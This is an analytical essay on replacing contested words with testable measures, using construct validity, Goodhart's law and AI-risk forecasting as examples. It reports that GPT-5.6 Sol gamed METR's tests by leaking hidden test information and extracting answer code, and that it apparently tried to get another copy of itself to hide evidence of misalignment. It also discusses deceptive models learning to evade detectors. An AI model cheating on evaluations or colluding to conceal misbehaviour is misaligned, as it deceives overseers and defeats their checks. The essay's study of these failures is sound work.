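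Psychologists face a similar problem when they write a test for something they can't observe directly, such as anxiety. In 1955 Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl wrote a classic discussion of construct validity, the degree to which a measure captures the property it is meant to measure. Researchers can check whether scores on an anxiety test change as anxiety should, such as by rising before an operation and falling after a sedative. If the scores rise with vocabulary instead, the test is probably measuring something else.

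People can apply a test consistently even if it doesn't capture what the original word was tracking. The agreement between MASK's automatic verdicts and the hand labels by Ren and colleagues is good evidence that the program applies their definition much as they would. It doesn't show that the definition captures lying, since they and the program could both label a role-playing model a liar.

### Wentworth on words and concepts

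These arguments can help a defender of the natural abstraction hypothesis. A critic used Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea of "language games" against it. On this view, words get their meanings from many changing social practices, so there is no fixed set of abstractions for minds to converge on. Wentworth replied that the hypothesis is about concepts, not words. Looking at what people attach words to can help us find natural abstractions, but the same word can refer to different abstractions in different contexts.

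This is a fair reply to someone who argues only from the fact that "family" means different things in different cultures. But if variation in how people use a word isn't evidence against the hypothesis, then agreement in how they use it can't be strong evidence for it, and both sides need some other way to identify concepts.

As a rough test of whether something is a natural abstraction, Wentworth asks whether people can usually work out what he means from a few examples, without a formal definition. He thinks human values clearly pass, but he is less sure about evolutionary fitness, which people usually get wrong until they see the definition. The test fits well with Putnam's account of "water", in which someone can point at a few lakes and leave the description for later.

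But an idea can pass this check even if nothing corresponds to it. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining voters' rankings of three or more candidates can satisfy a short list of reasonable-sounding conditions. A commenter told Wentworth that a voting rule which meets them all still *feels* like a natural concept. Wentworth agreed that people can have high-level ideas of things that can't exist, but added that we shouldn't find data in which a real voting system behaves like the impossible one. The check also involves only people, so if everybody understands "fairness" after three examples, this may be because the world contains a natural category of fairness, or because human brains and upbringings are alike.

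When Jenner and colleagues worried that nobody had run major experiments on the hypothesis, Wentworth answered that researchers are often not measuring what they think they are measuring. He had run some fairly simple checks on networks that read handwritten digits, and he thought he had plenty of evidence for a rough version of the hypothesis. The details he hadn't settled were the ones where it was hard to tell whether an experiment measured the right thing. For the same reason, he preferred to leave an idea as a sketch until he had found the right mathematics for it.

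That was a reasonable position for someone still developing a theory, since a premature test of "abstraction" could have been as misleading as Wedgwood's clay. It would be a poor one to hold permanently, because if we presume that every measurement misses the concept, no result can count against it. Wentworth has since published exact conditions for a natural latent, so critics no longer have to guess what he wants to measure.

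### Is there anything to lose?

The objection assumes that the word was tracking something. It may have been tracking a real cluster, meaning a group of things that share many properties for a common reason. Samples of water, for example, are alike in boiling point, density and what they dissolve because they are made of the same molecules. A description written by someone who doesn't know the common reason can easily put the boundary of the cluster in the wrong place. But if people just drew a line somewhere convenient, there is no hidden boundary for a new description to miss.

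People who believe in natural abstractions have the most reason to distrust quick definitions, because they think a definition can fail to match the world's own categories. *Abstractions are not Natural* argues that systems draw their categories to suit their senses and goals, and doubts that the world has any of its own. On that view, a replacement can be inconvenient, but it can't be faulted for failing to match the world's categories.

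Even without a cluster, a replacement can lose something that people were using the word for. A metal bench and a wooden bench may both be at 5°C on a winter morning, but the metal one feels colder because it draws heat out of the body faster. People can warn each other about this with the everyday word "cold", but not by giving the temperature. Once somebody has noticed the loss, they can describe it without the word, by saying that the metal bench will chill your hand sooner, and we can then measure that too.

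Some words track one thing in familiar cases but could refer to any of several things in unfamiliar ones. Bridgman gave the example of a motorist who works out his speed using milestones and his dashboard clock instead of clocks beside the road. For any real car, the two methods agree almost perfectly. But according to special relativity, a moving clock runs slow, so a car doing 99% of the speed of light by the roadside clocks would be doing about seven times the speed of light by its own. Neither answer is a mistake, because nobody before Einstein had needed to choose which of these two quantities "speed" meant.

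"Deception" may be more like "speed" than like "water". In people, an intention to mislead usually goes together with a belief that the statement is false and some benefit from being believed. The tent chatbot has some of these features without the others. There may be a hidden fact about which combination the word refers to, as Putnam's argument would suggest, or people may never have had to decide. If they never did, a researcher loses nothing by studying one feature, as long as they say which one and don't assume that the others are present too.

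Anyone who objects that a test misses what the word was tracking should therefore try to describe a case where the test gives the wrong result. Daniell could do this for the clay thermometer. People in 1750 couldn't have done it for "water", so a description can be wrong before anyone can say how. But unless the word expresses a bedrock concept, an objector who can't describe such a case, even an imaginary one, hasn't given the other side much reason to change the test.

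### One model, three time horizons

In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave the model over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. The 50% time horizon is the length of task that the model completes half the time. That length is how long a person would need, not how long the model can keep running, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out.

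The trouble was that GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task didn't allow. In some tasks it hid code in its early submissions that revealed information about the secret tests its program would have to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. It calculated the time horizon in three ways:

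| How METR scored cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, which is its usual rule | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same model and the same attempts. Transformer reports that, by the usual rule, GPT-5.6 Sol was roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind its Claude Mythos. If cheating counted as success, GPT-5.6 Sol would be far ahead of Opus 4.6. Excluding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The upper end of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

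Two people who agree about everything the model did could use these numbers to argue about how "capable" it is. If they taboo the word, they may find that they want to know different things. Someone who plans to give the model a week of programming work should count a cheated task as a failure, because they want a program that works. But a person worried that the model might break into a badly secured computer has reason to count a clever exploit as a sign of skill, so neither can get the other's answer from their own number.

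METR didn't regard any of the three as a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. It relied instead on the long-term trend in AI and on other benchmark scores, and judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks. So METR treated "capability" as something its own measure could get wrong. That was sensible, but outsiders can't fully check the judgement, because the other scores came from OpenAI. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says this didn't change any of its conclusions.

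### How much can careful measurement recover?

People can use a testable replacement without claiming, as Bridgman did, that the test is the word's whole meaning. The psychologist Edward Tolman measured hunger in his rats by the time since their last feeding. He didn't deny that hunger is a feeling, but he needed something he could control in an experiment. The philosopher Uljana Feest, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes definitions like Tolman's as "partially and temporarily specifying" how scientists use a concept. A test used this way provides evidence that the concept applies, but it can be wrong.

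But this makes disputes harder to settle, because anyone who dislikes a result can now say that the indicator was misleading. That objection deserves attention only if it comes with a reason others can check, as Daniell's did.

Using several indicators can help show whether one of them is misleading. In the 1950s, psychologists began to define a concept by more than one procedure, an approach called "multiple" or "convergent" operationism. If an animal that hasn't eaten for a day also eats faster and works harder for food, all three measures of hunger are unlikely to be wrong in the same way. Disagreement is useful too, as when two scores for representational similarity led to different conclusions about whether AI models converge. But several measures can share a fault. If all the models learned from people, more scores won't show what other systems would learn.

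Researchers can also revise a replacement when it misclassifies clear cases, and they can sometimes measure how badly it does. Pinder describes an experiment by Jonah Schupbach on a formula for how well a hypothesis *h* explains some evidence *e*:

[P(*h* | *e*) − P(*h* | not *e*)] / [P(*h* | *e*) + P(*h* | not *e*)]

Suppose urn A holds three black balls and one white, urn B holds one black and three white, and someone draws a black ball from an urn picked at random. The probability that the urn is A is 3/4 after a black ball and 1/4 after a white one. One formula for rating explanations gives "it came from A" a score of (3/4 − 1/4) / (3/4 + 1/4), or 0.5, and "it came from B" a score of −0.5. Schupbach showed people a series of draws and asked them how good each explanation was. On average, this formula matched their answers more closely than the others he compared.

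Schupbach's method needs cases where people's judgements are a good guide. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda doubt that anyone has enough clear examples of strategic deception by AI models, so the method is least useful for "deception", one of the words that most needs it. Ordinary judgements can also be wrong. Ishmael, the narrator of Moby-Dick, was sure that the whale is a fish, but biologists classify it as a mammal.

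To decide whether to change the test or the judgement, it helps to ask, as Chalmers advises, what role we want the word to play. He expects that there will usually be several roles and several things that play them, just as biologists could reasonably call different things "genes".

Asking what roles a word plays is the best of the replies, because it turns a vague fear of losing something into a list of what the replacement has to do. Chalmers argues that finding an exact definition of a limit was progress in mathematics because limits play many roles, such as in defining continuous functions and derivatives. But a list of roles can be incomplete. In 1750, for example, nobody would have listed "contains two hydrogen atoms for each oxygen atom" among the things they needed from water. Chalmers also allows that a language refined by long use may already capture important distinctions. This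 is a reason to keep the old word available after finding a replacement, though not necessarily to trust it.

### Goodhart's law

A testable replacement can be good enough to settle an argument and still be dangerous to use as a target. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once authorities try to use it for control. People now usually state **Goodhart's law** more simply: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

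A measure usually changes with the property it stands for, but not always. The exceptions may be rare as long as nobody is trying to raise the score. Once somebody is trying, any method that raises the score serves their purpose, even one that leaves the property unchanged.

Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 AI models are deceptive, and that a detector flags 90 of them along with 9 of the 900 honest ones. Two researchers who disagree about whether deception is common can use the detector, because it flags 99 models, which is close to the true number. If a developer then discards every flagged model, 10 deceptive models remain among 901, and the share of deceptive models falls from 10% to about 1%. But the detector misses all 10, so running it again would suggest that there are none.

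Training can have a worse effect than this, because it changes models instead of only choosing among them. If a developer trains a model until the detector stops flagging it, the model may have stopped deceiving people, or it may have learned to deceive them in a way the detector misses. Both changes bring the same reward. Soares also argues, in discussing deep deceptiveness, that a model could lose every recognizably deceptive thought and still act on plans that depend on people being wrong.

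METR considered this danger when interpreting GPT-5.6 Sol's bad behaviour. The model cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly, and OpenAI reported incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misalignment. METR found it reassuring that people had caught this, and it approved of OpenAI's decision not to train against the model's written reasoning, because such training could teach a model to conceal its intentions. If future models misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, because those models could have learned to evade detection. It thinks testing a model before release can't rule this out, and that evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

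Developers can keep one test out of training and use it only as a check. This helps, but the check becomes less effective if they use it repeatedly to decide what to release. Suppose a deceptive model has a 10% chance of passing, and a developer whose training method always produces deceptive models keeps making new ones until one passes. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one of the first 20 passes is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. The developer would probably release a deceptive model without ever having trained on the test.

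## Does agreeing on predictions in advance settle disagreements?

Two people who have banned a contested word and agreed on a test can each write down what they expect and wait for the result. Researchers could directly test whether banning words helps by taking pairs of people who are arguing over a word, telling half of the pairs to ban it and the other half to define it, and counting how many disputes each method ends. None of the studies below made that comparison, but they are the closest evidence because in each of them people who disagreed stated their expectations in terms both sides accepted.

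An agreed prediction can leave a dispute standing for at least three reasons:

- The prediction didn't capture the theory behind it, so the theory's supporters lose little if it fails.
- The two sides draw different conclusions from the same result.
- The observation that would decide the matter is too far in the future.

### Forecasting a catastrophe by 2100

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on risks to humanity. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster (someone with an exceptional forecasting record) gave 0.38%, and neither group persuaded the other. Some readers suspected that the two sides hadn't spent enough time on each other's arguments. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a smaller, more intensive study that the institute ran in April and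 May 2023.

The researchers recruited 11 "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters, and 11 "concerned" participants, who were AI safety researchers or generalists with a good knowledge of the subject. Both groups forecast the same event, an "existential catastrophe" caused by AI before 2100, so they didn't have to agree on what makes AI "dangerous". The researchers defined the catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, either the population stays below a million or the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year.

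Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with somebody from the other group. They summarized each other's views and looked for cruxes, which in this study were questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would, on average, change their forecasts the most. The participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas and turned 33 of them into quick forecasting questions. For each question, participants estimated how likely a "yes" was and how likely they would then think a catastrophe was.

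The skeptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI more seriously after GPT-4's release, which had little to do with the skeptics' arguments.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The forecasts of a typical skeptic and a typical concerned participant were 22.7 percentage points apart. On average, they could expect learning the answer to narrow that gap to 21.5 points, or by about 5%.

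A particular answer could change somebody's forecast by much more than the average. In an example from the report, a person who gives a 25% chance of catastrophe sees a 20% chance of some good news. If the news arrives, their forecast falls to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, their forecast rises to 29.7%. Weighted by their probabilities, these forecasts must average 25%, because someone who expected to end up higher or lower should change their forecast now.

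By the same arithmetic, a skeptic at 0.1% can't coherently give more than a 10% chance to reaching 1% later, since a tenth of 1% is already 0.1%. Skeptics' expected movement is therefore small partly because their forecasts start very low, and not necessarily because they are stubborn. Rosenberg and colleagues also didn't ask how people would react if several surprising things happened together.

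Different timelines seem to explain much of the remaining disagreement. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people in over 95% of economically relevant domains of thinking by 2100 (the median probability was 90% among the skeptics and 88% in the concerned group). But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450. Almost nothing that happens before 2030 would much surprise someone who expects this to take four centuries.

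The groups' forecasts were much closer when the researchers asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of bad outcomes, including a halving of the population and very low well-being. The median was 40% in the concerned group and 30% among the skeptics. People who argue over whether AI is "a serious risk" may therefore be thinking of different outcomes and different centuries. People can also agree that the risk is serious even if their forecasts are far apart. One skeptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", so he could agree with someone whose forecast was 25 times higher.

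Participants could also predict the same answer but draw different conclusions from it. Suppose the question is whether an AI will resist being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that a concerned participant who imagines a "yes" may picture an AI defying powerful governments, while a skeptic may picture a harmless incident that only technically meets the criteria. They could discover this difference beforehand by tabooing "resist".

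Many of the near-term questions captured only one side's reasons. The concerned group's best cruxes were mostly about alignment research, and the skeptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power in harmful ways. The groups' underlying outlooks also differed, and no single result by 2030 would test either one. The skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and distrusted arguments with many steps, while the concerned group pointed out that humans had driven many less intelligent species extinct.

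Misunderstanding doesn't seem to have been the main problem. In a survey after the project, each group's summary of the other's best arguments largely matched the other group's own summary, although some participants still felt misunderstood.

Progress in many AI capabilities was not a strong crux either, so people could be badly wrong about it and still have little reason to change their forecasts of catastrophe. Some of them have been wrong about it. You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a secondary source, reports that a September 2025 follow-up to the 2022 tournament found that superforecasters had given only a 9.7% probability to AI results that then occurred. In the tournament, superforecasters had expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts had expected it in 2030, but it happened in 2025.

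### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

Yudkowsky and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano had also made forecasts about this medal. In late 2021 they were arguing about how advanced AI would arrive. Christiano expected fairly gradual change, with a good chance of several years of very fast economic growth first, while Yudkowsky thought a sudden jump was more likely. To find something they could test sooner, they settled on the Olympiad, a yearly contest of six problems for the world's best school-age mathematicians.

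In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would be able to win gold at the International Math Olympiad in at least one of the years 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those years. His rule, quoted in the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, was to count problem 6 as the hardest unless certain combinations of topics made problem 3 the better choice.

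Yudkowsky and Christiano staked credibility on the result instead of money. Yudkowsky had given an AI a 16% chance of winning gold, and Christiano had given it 8%. If an AI won gold, an onlooker who had trusted the two men equally should give Yudkowsky's forecasts twice as much weight as Christiano's. If none did, the onlooker should give Christiano's forecasts about 1.1 times as much weight as Yudkowsky's, because Christiano had given that outcome 92% and Yudkowsky had given it 84%. A commenter thought both factors were too large for a question neither man had studied closely, and suggested 1.05 and 1.005 instead. Christiano largely agreed.

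In July 2025 Google and OpenAI both announced that experimental language models had solved five of that year's six problems, just enough for gold. Two commenters on Christiano's post disagreed about what the terms of the bet required. One thought the result didn't yet meet them but was close to a win for Yudkowsky, while the other thought it was enough that the technical capability existed by the end of 2025. On any reasonable reading, though, Yudkowsky's forecast did better.

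It is much less clear what we can infer from the result about how advanced AI will arrive. Christiano had worried from the start that a medal was a noisy measure, because some problems are nearly mechanical and an AI would have four chances to get an easy set. A commenter who had served on the jury of a similar contest pointed out that in 2015 a program with specialized methods for geometry and certain equations might have scored 35 points out of 42 without being able to solve the hardest problem. The 2025 winners were language models, not specialized solvers, so their medals are better evidence of general ability than the commenter had feared.

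Even so, Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, had warned in *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* that "AI wins gold" could mean very different things depending on the problems. Afterwards, it argued in *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) that the five solved problems were no harder than those AI systems could already solve, and that the sixth was much harder than any they had solved. On this account, none of the problems was at the right difficulty to reveal new ability. The AI systems won gold without doing what Christiano had thought least likely.

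Christiano wrote in 2022 that a gold would perhaps raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. He added that he would raise it by less if an AI won in only some of the years and couldn't solve the hardest problems, which is roughly what happened. But we can't infer from these plans what either man concluded three years later. The plans also concern when powerful AI will arrive, and somebody could decide that it will come much sooner and still expect the change to be gradual.

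The two men had tried to find a prediction closer to their main disagreement. Christiano offered to bet on a 25% chance of four consecutive years of over 10% economic growth before 2045, caused by automation. Yudkowsky would have won once the end of the world looked too close for four such years to happen first, and Christiano admitted that this was an unsatisfying time to pay out. They also looked for events that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, but found no "clean disagreements that would resolve before the end of days". They compromised on the medal because it would have an answer soon, and they learned less about their theories as a result. One commenter had lost track of which views about AI had produced the disagreement.

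### Two theories of consciousness

Neuroscientists have tried the same approach on a question they could test without waiting decades for evidence. According to global neuronal workspace theory, we become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, and the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, plays a central part. In integrated information theory, consciousness is a network's ability to influence itself, and the network responsible is probably mostly towards the back of the brain.

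*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the Cogitate Consortium, in which supporters of both theories worked with neutral researchers. David Chalmers, who proposed the method of elimination, is a co-author. The group registered its predictions in advance, along with the criteria for passing or failing and what each outcome would mean. Neutral teams then collected and analysed the data.

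The researchers measured brain activity in 256 people who looked at pictures of faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, each shown for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. Two groups had brain scans, and 34 patients with epilepsy had electrodes inside their skulls. Everybody could see the pictures clearly, so the rival theorists didn't need to agree on a definition of "consciousness" or on how to classify borderline cases.

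| Question | Workspace theory's prediction | Integrated information theory's prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does brain activity reveal what a person sees? | The front as well as the back | Best at the back, with nothing gained by adding the front | Both areas revealed whether it was a face or an object, but only the back clearly revealed which way a face was turned. Adding the front didn't help. |
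| What happens while a picture stays on the screen? | A burst at the front when it appears and another when it disappears | Activity at the back for as long as it lasts | In the main analysis, none of 655 electrodes at the front showed both bursts. At the back, 25 of 657 showed lasting activity. |
| Which areas synchronize? | The front, briefly, with areas that respond to faces or objects | Areas within the back, for as long as the picture lasts | The agreed measure supported neither. An exploratory one found brief links that fit workspace theory better. |

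Ferrante and colleagues said the results challenged central claims of both theories, and declined to name a winner. Supporters of integrated information theory wrote in the discussion published with the paper that the results corroborated their overall claim. They thought the missing synchronization was quite possibly due to too few electrodes in the right place, and that synchronization might occur at lower frequencies than they had predicted. Supporters of workspace theory have also published their own reading of the data, according to *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026).

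These replies show that people can draw different conclusions even after agreeing in writing on what a result would mean. But the agreement made some excuses harder to defend. The point about electrodes is reasonable, because only 12 of them were in the early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. Workspace theorists can't as easily blame weak signals for the missing second burst, because electrodes at the front responded strongly when the same pictures appeared, and the analysis found both bursts in other parts of the brain.

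The predictions also didn't capture the whole of either theory. Both have a mathematical or computational core that is hard to test directly, so the consortium tested each theory's claim about where in the brain consciousness arises. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledged that a theorist could change the location and keep the core. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, a paper from a similar collaboration, explains that this problem may be hard to avoid, because an experiment about which every theory has to make a prediction may test something peripheral to some of them.

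Time was much less of an obstacle here because all the planned observations had been collected. The disagreement about electrodes is also specific enough to investigate. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) sets out plans to test the two theories in mice and non-human primates. Supporters of integrated information theory had already suggested checking their explanation with denser recordings in animals.

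The New York Times (2025) reported that the collaboration's study ran into the kind of conflict its organizers had hoped to avoid. After the first results came out in 2023, researchers published an open letter that called integrated information theory pseudoscience. The neuroscientist Christof Koch, who supports the theory, thinks the results prompted the letter, but Scientific American reports that another neuroscientist, Anil Seth, sees it more as a symptom of a field in which everyone has their own theory.

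Koch also lost a 25-year bet with Chalmers that researchers would find how the brain produces consciousness. Nautilus' *Inside the Big Bet on Consciousness* describes the collaboration's results as supporting his concession. He could concede without giving up his theory because the bet was about how quickly the field would progress.

### Would banning a word have helped?

In all three cases, people still disagreed after replacing the contested words with agreed descriptions. Tabooing can succeed even then by exposing the dispute that remains, as the forecasts of catastrophe did. We don't know how these people would have fared without agreed predictions, because no comparison group argued in the ordinary way.

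Other collaborations between opponents suggest that complete changes of mind are rare. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, questioned 29 scholars from 13 such projects. About 34% said that they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, 24% said that nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated. No scholar reported that the results favoured the other side, but five complained that their opponents hadn't changed their minds enough. These were self-reports, all from projects that had finished or nearly finished.

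That last restriction matters particularly for tabooing. Isch and colleagues say that some scientific conflicts are illusions, because scholars use the same word for different things and never clarify what they disagree about. Opponents who plan an experiment together have to clarify this early, and one participant recalled first discovering that they had operationalized their variables differently. If such a discovery ends the dispute, the opponents may have no experiment left to run and no paper to publish. Published collaborations will therefore include few verbal disputes and many disputes that remain after terms are clarified, so we can't use them to estimate how often banning a word would end an argument.

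The Olympiad forecasts and the study of AI risk have a similar bias, because the people in them had already found a disagreement they could express in numbers. The commenters who argued about natural abstractions were still working out which observations would count against whose view.
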